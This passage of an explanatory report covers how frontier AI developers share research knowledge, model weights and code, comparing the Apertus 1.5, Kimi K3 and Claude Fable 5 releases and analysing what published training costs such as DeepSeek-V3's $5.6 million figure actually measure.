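# Sharing frontier AI research knowledge and releasing model weights and code

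## What a frontier AI developer can release

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, by 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer can share what it knows about building models through papers and technical reports. It can also give away a finished model, as a file of numbers with software that runs it. Some developers do both, while others keep the model on their own machines and sell access over the internet. A training method is of little use to someone who cannot afford to train a model, but anyone with the necessary hardware can run a finished one. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how far each kind of sharing should go, and they often use the word "open" for both.

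### From raw text to a running service

A developer starts building a large language model by gathering web pages, books, program code and, increasingly, images and sound. It discards what it judges to be junk or legally risky and cuts the rest into tokens, the short fragments that a model handles as single units. This work produces a dataset and the code that prepared it, and it involves many decisions. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these decisions for Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions. For the first version, the team used 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, kept to permissively licensed sources, and removed sites from old web crawls if their owners had since opted out.

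A developer can also release the architecture, the fixed sequence of arithmetic that turns a string of tokens into a guess at the next one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a "mixture of experts" that routes each token to 16 of 896 sub-networks, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers are active at a time, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. An architecture fits into a configuration file and a modest amount of code. Developing one takes much longer than writing it down, and involves trial runs that outsiders may never see.

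In pre-training, the developer runs the dataset through the network and, after each batch of tokens, slightly adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights contain what the model has learned and, with suitable code, are enough to run it. Developers call the computation used in training "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Pre-training leaves the developer with the weights of a "base model", checkpoints (copies saved during training), and the training code that coordinated a large number of chips.

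A base model can continue text but is a poor assistant until it has been post-trained. The developer usually starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that, for K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one by training a single model on their outputs. During training and evaluation, the company created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are small virtual machines where a model can try things out. Besides new weights, this stage produces example sets, practice environments and scoring code, all of which another developer might want.

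In the last stage, serving, the developer loads the weights onto chips and uses the model to answer requests. Serving requires software that splits the model across machines, and a commercial service also needs filters and monitoring. Deployable code is software that outsiders can run without modification to serve, fine-tune or train a model.

Two other products don't belong to any single stage. One is the technical report, in which the developer describes as much of the above as it chooses. The other is unwritten know-how, such as which promising ideas failed or what to do when a training run goes wrong in its third week. Outsiders get this know-how mostly when employees leave the company.

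### Degrees of release

At one extreme the developer uses a model only internally. Outsiders cannot run it, and they know about it what the developer tells them.

Hosted access is the usual commercial arrangement. The developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Customers use the model on the developer's terms. Some services also let them fine-tune it but don't give them the resulting weights. Customers can check the model's behavior only as the service delivers it. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, a 2026 paper on simulating survey respondents, contrasts open weights, which a researcher can keep fixed and rerun indefinitely, with hosted versions, which can change over time. A host can also intervene between the user and the model. When Moonshot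 AI tested K3 against its rivals, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in one coding benchmark, and Moonshot warned that these may have lowered Fable 5's score.

With a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to people who apply or accept conditions. Access may require anything from ticking a box to passing a real vetting process. The developer controls who it gives the weights to, but has little control over what they do with them afterwards.

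Anyone can download an open-weight model without such vetting. A recipient can run it privately or pay any of several hosts to do so. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that the cost of renting chips therefore capped the price of using DeepSeek's R1, whose weights came out in January 2025, whereas the only vendor of a closed model could have set the price itself. A recipient can also modify the model substantially. The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), and within about a month of K3's release another firm was offering to fine-tune all of K3's weights for customers.

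Most individuals, however, will use a model as large as K3 through a hosted service whether or not its weights are open, though open weights give them a choice of host. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Dell's copy of the model card lists only one compatible Dell machine, a server with NVIDIA B300 chips. Applied Compute had to rebuild parts of its own training system before it could offer fine-tuning, as Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*.

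Open weights alone are not enough to retrain a model from scratch or fully check how it was made. Both require the remaining components. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, also defines open source AI. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) summarises the definition as requiring the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built that data. The terms must also let people use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. As an example of research that weights alone would not allow, the OSI cites work on Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers with Olmo's full dataset and checkpoints injected new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise some and forget others.

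Under the definition, a system can qualify with either its training data or a description of that data. If the developer releases only the description, an outsider can build a similar system but cannot repeat the training exactly. Even if the developer releases everything, the outsider must still pay for the compute to retrain the system.

### Three releases compared

A developer decides both who may have the model and which components come with it, so these degrees do not form a single scale on which each degree adds to the one before. Apertus 1.5, for example, is the most complete of the three releases below, but it has an access restriction that Kimi K3 does not.

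| | Apertus 1.5 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, by gated download | One size, 2.8 trillion parameters, open download | Withheld; hosted access only |
| Training data | Public, with a list of versions and licences | Withheld; Moonshot describes how it collected the data | Withheld |
| Code | Full training and evaluation code | Selected infrastructure, plus code to run the model | Withheld |
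| Account of methods | Technical report, recipes and a charter of values | 47-page technical report | No full training recipe |
| Terms | Apache 2.0, with an acceptable-use policy | Kimi K3 License | The provider's terms of service |

Xu and colleagues aimed to let outsiders retrace every stage from public material. Along with the final models, they published the base model and the versions from successive post-training stages, so researchers can see what each stage changed. They also released the fine-tuning examples, the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the code for everything from data preparation to evaluation. Their download gate records that the user has accepted the acceptable-use policy and lets the team send updates to whoever deploys the models.

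Moonshot's release is harder to classify, partly because it came in stages. Two of K3's main architectural ideas, Kimi Delta Attention (a more efficient way to handle long texts) and Attention Residuals (which lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier ones), were already public when the model appeared. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3 as a hosted product on 16 July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted at the time that the company had not disclosed the training data, the training methods or even the number of active parameters. Moonshot released the weights and the technical report eleven days after the blog post.

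The report contains much more than advertising. According to Moonshot's release announcement, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), the report covers the architecture, with experiments that test the parts separately; a vision component trained from scratch; how Moonshot synthesized practice tasks for reinforcement learning; and full results on nearly 20 internal test sets. Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*, also list the method for predicting how performance grows with scale, and a four-stage schedule that extended the model's working memory from about 8,000 tokens to a million. Diogenes counted six code repositories in the release under permissive licences, including the communication library Moonshot used to train the model across many chips and the sandbox system from its reinforcement learning.

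A rival laboratory can learn a good deal about how Moonshot built K3, but it cannot reproduce the model from scratch without the training datasets. Moonshot released only its methodology for collecting them, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* observes.

Claude Fable 5 is an example of a closed model. Anthropic lets customers use it but doesn't release its components. Developers of closed models commonly publish a "system card", a document on a model's test results and safeguards that can be long. Customers can learn from it what to expect from the model, but it gives competitors much less help in building one. An open-weight model doesn't always come with more information than a closed one. The Korean survey study compared Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash with LG's open-weight K-EXAONE. Google had documented the date at which its model's knowledge stops, but LG had not.

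Among these three, the models released more completely are less capable. In the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's team ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models trail open-weight ones. Three cases cannot show that openness causes this gap. Apertus is far smaller than K3, and Xu and colleagues attribute the scarcity of fully open models to the rising cost of development, which seems at least as good an explanation.

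### What "open" leaves unsaid, and what the licence adds

The word "open" alone gives a reader little information about a release. Moonshot's slogan for K3 is "Open Frontier Intelligence", while the Apertus team calls its models "fully open", by which it means open in weights, data, code, recipes and values. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) complain that developers often call a release open when they have shared only the weights, and that the word therefore tends to overstate how transparent a system is. It is more useful to ask which components are public and on what terms.

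Licence terms can matter as much as the components released. Apache 2.0, the licence on Apertus, lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the required notices. Moonshot AI's licence for K3, printed on the download page *Kimi-K3*, is almost as permissive but adds two conditions. A company that sells access to language models and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million US dollars over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The earlier Kimi K2 licence had only the display rule, so Moonshot has tightened its terms as its models have improved.

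K3 seems to fail the OSI's test whether or not Moonshot's account of its data is detailed enough, because the licence requires some users to ask the rights holder for permission. Apertus comes much closer to passing, but its gate and acceptable-use policy are still slightly at odds with the freedom to use a system without restriction, and a strict reader might object to them.

A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them, and a licence restricts only users who respect it or whom the developer can take to court. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it.

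### From routine publication to a mixed pattern

A developer can also publish a method without releasing a frontier product. The best-known example is "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper in which eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer architecture. They also shared the code for their models, which translated English into German and French. The largest took three and a half days to train on eight chips. Readers could not get a chatbot from the paper or the code, but the paper explained the design clearly enough for others to build on. Apertus and K3 both derive from that design, although K3 replaces about three-quarters of the standard attention layers with Moonshot's more efficient variant.

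In 2017 the large laboratories routinely published that way. OpenAI departed from this practice in 2019 by holding back the largest version of GPT-2 for some months over fears of misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper but offered the model only as a hosted service, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, data and training compute. Meta, by contrast, released the weights of its Llama models that year, first to approved researchers and then widely. Chinese developers went further. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and six months later *Kimi K2* (2025) came with weights, a new training method and the size of its training dataset. After K3, dozens of companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Google and OpenAI signed after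 first abstaining, though both sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

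## How research knowledge differs from weights and code

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 and a report on how it built the model. A company that wants a coding assistant on its own servers needs the weights and can skip most of the report. Researchers at a laboratory that already has a stronger model will probably read the report closely but have little use for the weights.

### What counts as research knowledge

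*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a study from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, meant to help developers protect their secrets from theft. Drawing on consultations with 20 experts, it defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that "materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. The definition covers both an idea and its practical implementation. It excludes compute, raw datasets and finished weights. It also excludes what the whole field already knows, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error), unless a developer has built it into something proprietary.

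Anyone deciding what to publish needs a slightly wider category than RAND's definition. Research knowledge is the methods, recipes, experimental results and know-how that developers use to build models, whether or not anyone has written them down. It includes published methods, even though they are no longer secret. It also includes failed experiments, which fit RAND's definition awkwardly because a failed technique improves nothing. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that they mean all know-how that could speed up an outsider's progress, which could include a record of failures.

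RAND sorts insights into three classes by the stage at which they apply. Training insights change what a developer trains or how. They include the transformer design, rules for filtering web text, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with compute and data. Post-training insights improve a base model that has already been trained, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's preferences between answers. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. Quantization does the first by storing each weight in fewer bits, and chain-of-thought prompting does the second by asking the model to reason step by step.

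The classes overlap. RAND lists chain-of-thought prompting under both post-training and deployment, and describes distillation as a training strategy in one place and a way to cut serving costs in another. The classes are still useful because they roughly correspond to what a recipient must already have. A new architecture is of little use to someone who cannot train a model from scratch. A post-training method requires a base model's weights and some compute, and a prompting trick requires only access to a hosted model.

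### Properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect its value to whoever obtains it (transferability and shelf life).

Pieces of research knowledge vary enormously in size. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI companies have "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Custom training pipelines, by contrast, can have tens of thousands of lines. A small insight can still be important. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

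Access is the number of people who must know the method to do their jobs. A small team can keep an experimental result to itself, but it has to share a new architecture with everyone who will run it. LMSYS, which develops the serving software SGLang, worked with Moonshot and NVIDIA to have its code ready when K3's weights came out (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026). Engineers outside Moonshot presumably knew details of the design before the public did.

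A training recipe can exist as code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, and a thief needs only one of these. Departing staff are one way it can get out, as Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may not show, but any user could see that OpenAI's first reasoning model worked through a problem before answering. Amodei told the same audience that OpenAI had introduced such models and Anthropic had since made its own.

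Muon is a good example of both transferability and shelf life. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns errors on a batch of training data into adjustments to the weights. For each matrix of weights, an optimizer of this kind keeps a running average M of recent gradients, which point in the direction that would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the size of the update in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which makes the update about the same size in every direction. It computes this approximation with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called a Newton–Schulz iteration.

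The idea behind Muon can be explained in a paragraph, and other developers have used it successfully. Moonshot trained trillion-parameter models with Muon and invented a correction, called QK-Clip, for one side effect, runaway growth in the model's attention scores. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another developer's language model, describes training with Muon and QK-Clip. The engineering was harder to transfer. The Motif team devised its own way of dividing Muon's calculations among chips. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot succeeded at scale partly by luck, because the training software of the time happened to store data in a layout that suited Muon. Later versions of the software dropped that layout.

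How long a research insight gives an advantage depends on how soon someone else discovers it or finds a better method. RAND notes that this can be weeks for some insights and years for others. Muon first appeared in a 2024 blog post, and researchers were still refining it two years later, which is a long time in this field. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites the post and several of these 2026 refinements.

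### Ready capability and the power to build

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute. Someone who obtains the weights gets the result of those investments without making them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this immediate, deployable capability. The holder can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it with no further research. A research insight gives its holder what they call a "generative advantage". The holder can apply it to several generations of models and adapt it to different equipment, but needs compute, data and skilled staff to do so.

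Released weights become outdated because they stay the same while newer models improve. K3's weights will do in 2030 exactly what they did in July 2026, but Moonshot already released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in early November. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives scores from Agent Arena, which ranks models by signals from real users' sessions, such as praise, complaints and failed commands. K3.1 Pro performed 5.1% better than the average model, and K3 only 0.9% better.

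Weights are also less ready to use than the contrast with research knowledge suggests. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro gives a one-line command that starts the model, but the command works only for someone with enough hardware and relies on software that other people had to write. LMSYS reports that K3's architecture broke most of the assumptions built into serving software.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how much time a release of weights saves a recipient. Let T be the time, counted from the release, at which the recipient would have obtained an adequate substitute anyway, and ℓ the lag between the release and when the recipient can use the weights. The recipient then has effective use from time min(T, ℓ), so the release saves it max(0, T − ℓ). The model covers only weights, but the same arithmetic works for a published method if ℓ also includes the time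 needed to gather data, adapt the code and train.

### Three recipients

Suppose five engineers with a budget for rented servers get K3's weights. Using public software, they can have the model running in perhaps a few days. They could never have trained anything like it, so T is the time they would have waited for someone else to release a comparable model, and they gain nearly all of it. They can fine-tune the model, but they will depend on someone else for the next generation.

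If the same five engineers had a complete written recipe for K3 but no weights, they would have to collect the training data and pre-train a network of K3's size before they could start post-training, which needs teacher models and millions of sandboxes. A comparable public model would almost certainly appear before they finished, so the recipe would save them no time. It may still have some value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people without the means to use an insight could sell it to someone who has them, or use part of it to close one specific gap.

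The engineers could also wait for costs to fall. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. By the time the five engineers could afford to follow the recipe, K3 would be far behind the best models. That lag is reassuring if the concern is commercial competition, but less so if the concern is a particular dangerous ability, because the ability does not become less dangerous with age.

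A large laboratory that receives only the recipe cannot use it to serve more customers in the first week, because its engineers must first rewrite the methods for their own software and chips and test them at small scale. But it has the compute, data and staff to do this, so the delay might be months, and it can use whatever works in its next model and later ones. It may gain less from any single method, because a strong laboratory might soon have found the method itself. It would also gain little from K3's weights if it already had a better model. The leading laboratory should therefore prefer the recipe to the weights, unlike the five engineers.

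Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to illustrate how research knowledge gives the power to build models. People compare two outputs, a and b, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r so that the probability of people preferring a is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs with higher scores. Christiano and colleagues described the method publicly in June 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. RAND argues that an adversary who had obtained it earlier would have had no model to deploy, but could have greatly improved the usability of every large language model it trained from then on.

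The dates complicate this example. Christiano and colleagues applied their method to Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI did not publish InstructGPT, its general instruction-following model trained with RLHF, until 2022. A thief in early 2017 would have had no large language model to improve and might have had to wait years to benefit. Most of the advantage would have gone to an organisation that was about to train such models anyway. The example therefore supports RAND's qualification, that an insight's value depends on what its holder can do with it, at least as well as it supports the claim of a compounding advantage.

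### Cases near the boundary

People can run training code that needs only one command without understanding the method behind it. If the data comes with the code, they need no particular skill, only the money to pay for the run. For a small model, that can make the code almost as useful as the weights, since even the largest model in the 2017 transformer paper took only days to train. For a model like K3, almost no one could afford the run. Even researchers who work on smaller models find code a poor substitute for weights. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a review of research on models for satellite imagery and similar data, found that 19% of papers came with public code but no weights, so anyone who wanted to use those models would have to try to retrain them.

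A post-training method that needs little compute is research knowledge, but it is close to the boundary with weights and code because a small group can use it almost at once when suitable base weights are public. In low-rank adaptation, one of RAND's examples, the user freezes a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and learns a correction BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k, for some small number r. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the user trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that methods like this could let small teams or even individuals amplify the abilities of public base models. In terms of Commey's formula, each release of strong weights shortens the lag for every post-training method that works on them, including methods published years earlier.

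Some post-training is expensive, though. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains to much more compute and to reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Moonshot also reworked its training software, sandboxes and quality checks for practice tasks. The five engineers could download K3's weights and read the blog post, but they could not have produced K3.1 Pro.

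Releasing weights also reveals some research knowledge. To run a model, a recipient needs the exact sequence of calculations, so a developer that releases usable weights also discloses the architecture, in the accompanying code if not in a paper. K3's model card names the model's two main architectural ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that access to weights can expose some of the innovations behind them. The training process is much harder to recover. The weights file does not list the data mixture, the order of the training stages or the settings that an engineer changed when a run became unstable. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* makes a similar point, that weights may give insight into a model's architecture but do not come with the secrets of its training.

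Knowledge of what failed differs most from weights, because a finished model contains only the choices its developer kept. Papers also report failures much less often than successes. Those failures can be expensive. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars on its model but, like Anthropic, billions on the research and other work around it. He gave no breakdown, so the share spent on failed approaches is unknown.

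A list of failed experiments is more useful to a laboratory trying to improve on a successful recipe, which might otherwise repeat them, than to one that only wants to copy it. The copier can do without the list because the recipe already leaves the failures out. But a reported failure may reflect one laboratory's setup more than the idea. Muon scaled well for Moonshot partly because of how its software stored data, and a team with different software might have wrongly concluded that Muon does not scale.

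### Differences of kind and of degree

Some people treat irreversibility as the main difference because a developer cannot take weights back. A developer does give up a lot of control by releasing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do: monitor use, limit request rates, update safeguards, revoke a user's access and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. When the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, the company at first tried to have the copies taken down, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

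But a developer cannot take back a published method either, and its readers cannot unlearn it. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Muffett compares efforts to protect model weights to earlier attempts to control the Unix source code and the spread of cryptography, which is largely a body of methods. Muffett counts both attempts as failures.

Before release, a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that insights, by contrast, are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A method may therefore leak even if its developer never decides to publish it. Because insights are so scattered, RAND drew up separate security levels for them.

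Two differences do seem to be differences in kind, not just degree. First, weights contain the abilities of one particular model, while a method is not tied to any model, so someone must still train or modify one before the method has any effect. Second, usable weights reveal the architecture and sometimes more, but even a complete training recipe does not include the weights.

The other differences are matters of degree and change over time. Releases vary in how quickly a recipient can use them, how much money and skill that takes, and how long they stay valuable. A recipe becomes more like a finished model as training gets cheaper, code becomes more complete, and more strong base models become public. Anyone who argues that publishing a particular method is safer than releasing weights should therefore say who the recipient is and which models that recipient can already download.

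## What published training costs measure

Whether a laboratory can use a published recipe depends partly on what it costs to train a model, and published figures for that cost vary widely. In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. Outside analysts have estimated that the company spent more than a billion dollars on hardware. Both figures can be right, because people use "the cost of training" for at least four different quantities.

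### Four quantities with one name

DeepSeek's figure is the rental price of the final training run, which produced the released model. It equals the number of chip-hours the run used multiplied by the hourly price a cloud provider would charge per chip. A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay this price, but anyone who knows the chip-hours can calculate it.

Such a developer can instead estimate the amortised cost of hardware and energy. This is the value the chips lost while they were used for the training run, plus the cost of the electricity. Chips lose value as they age and better ones appear.

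Development compute is all the computing a developer uses to produce its models. It includes running small-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, failed attempts, training models that are never released, and the final training runs. It is hard to assign to one model because a single experiment can inform several, so the available figures mostly cover a company's spending over about a year.

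The broadest figures also include the pay of researchers and engineers, and sometimes the full purchase price of the hardware. An estimate can include either that price or the amortised cost of the same chips, since including both would count the chips twice. A newcomer raising money for a cluster needs to know the purchase price, while an established company deciding whether to train one more model needs the amortised cost.

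### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

An outsider can estimate a run's rental price without knowing the chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is always well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

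Most of the inputs for estimating V3's training compute come from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

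DeepSeek used H800 chips, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, and did much of the arithmetic in a fast 8-bit format called FP8. For training in that format, Denain and Wu take the chip's peak speed to be 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With 25% and $2, the calculation is:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.513 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 2.4 million chip-hours

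2.4 million × $2 ≈ $4.8 million

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate of 2.4 million GPU-hours covers only pre-training and is about 9% below DeepSeek's figure for that stage. The two would match at 23% utilisation.

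This agreement cannot rule out a modest understatement, because the formula gives anything from $2.6 million to $12 million across the full ranges that Denain and Wu allow. It does make a very large understatement unlikely. To conceal a run ten times the reported size, DeepSeek would have had to misstate either the number of active parameters, which anyone can check in the published weights, or the number of training tokens, which outsiders have no way to verify.

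The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and a similar number of chip-hours, about 2.5 million, but a cost of only $2.9 million. Nearly all of the difference in cost comes from a lower assumed price for computing. The dollar figure that made DeepSeek famous therefore depends partly on the assumed rental price, and at $3 an hour DeepSeek's run would have cost $8.4 million.

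Some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers because rivals had used so many more GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions these doubts and compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. A gap of about this size is expected from the two designs, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

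### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek stated that its total covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries. Many of V3's methods came from the excluded research and experiments. For example, DeepSeek had already tested the model's two main architectural ideas in V2, and the V3 total excludes the cost of developing them.

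It is less clear whether a published cost should include training other models that contributed to the final one. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling it from a model in its R1 series. The 5,000 hours of post-training could hardly have included training that model too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that distillation, synthetic data and reward models can all use significant compute that regulators' counts often omit. Two developers could do identical work and honestly report different costs because they counted different parts of it as the final run.

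Published figures can cover even less than DeepSeek's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects developers' disclosures and lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. That figure covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips, but excludes the cost of the earlier further pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens and of the older model on which MiniMax built M1.

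Other developers disclose GPU hours but no price. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, and the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million hours on newer H200 chips. At $2 an hour, these runs would cost about $4 million and $12 million, though an H200 would normally rent for more than an H800.

### Why the hardware bill is so much larger

DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 chips, enough to complete the training run's 2.788 million chip-hours in about 57 days. If a chip has a useful life of four years, the run used about 4% of the cluster's life, and buying the cluster would cost about 26 times as much as the run's share of it. If the company owns ten times as many chips as the run needed, because it also needs them to run experiments, train other models and serve customers, its hardware bill would be about 260 times the cost of the run. These are round numbers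 for illustration, but a company can in this way spend more than a billion dollars on hardware and still train a model for a few million.

The same gap appears at OpenAI. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. They found that purchase costs were generally about 10 to 100 times amortised costs. The billions that Amodei attributed to DeepSeek's wider work likewise cover more than its $5.6 million figure, so they do not refute it.

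Another company might be able to repeat DeepSeek's final training run for about $5.6 million if it already had the methods, the staff and access to rented chips. That amount would not be enough if it also had to discover the methods and buy its own cluster.

### Costs up to GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues made the most thorough early attempt to measure training costs. They selected 45 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each of the 45 came out between late 2015 and the end of 2023 and was among the ten most compute-intensive models at the time. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental, and interviewed people in the industry.

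They preferred the amortised method. They estimated what the chips, servers and networking had cost to buy, and assumed that this equipment lost about 28% of its value a year as better hardware appeared. They counted the value lost over a run's chip-hours as part of its cost. To estimate the cost of energy, they multiplied the chips' rated power by the share of it that chips typically draw, the data centre's overhead, the hours and the price of electricity.

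By this method, GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the data, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Gemini Ultra used more compute but cost less, partly because Google makes its own chips and avoids NVIDIA's markup, and partly because those chips had already lost roughly half their value by the time Google trained it. A model's amortised cost can therefore be lower just because its developer trained it later in the chips' life.

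Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. As a check, they repeated the exercise with cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average but a similar growth rate of 2.6 times a year. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. They considered their figures accurate only within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, the type of chip NVIDIA sells, and within a factor of five for models trained on Google's chips. GPT-4's final training run could have cost well over $100 million and still been within their margin of error.

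Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Research staff accounted for 29–49% of it, computing hardware for 47–65% and energy for 2–6%. The staff share is the least certain because they had to guess what each person named on a paper earned and how much time that person had spent on the project (a median of 20% of full-time work for most of the models). When they left company shares out of pay, staff accounted for 22–33% of the cost.

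To include experiments and failed attempts, they assumed that development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. They based that range on what was known about a few models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Later evidence on company spending points to a higher multiple.

### What 2026 models cost

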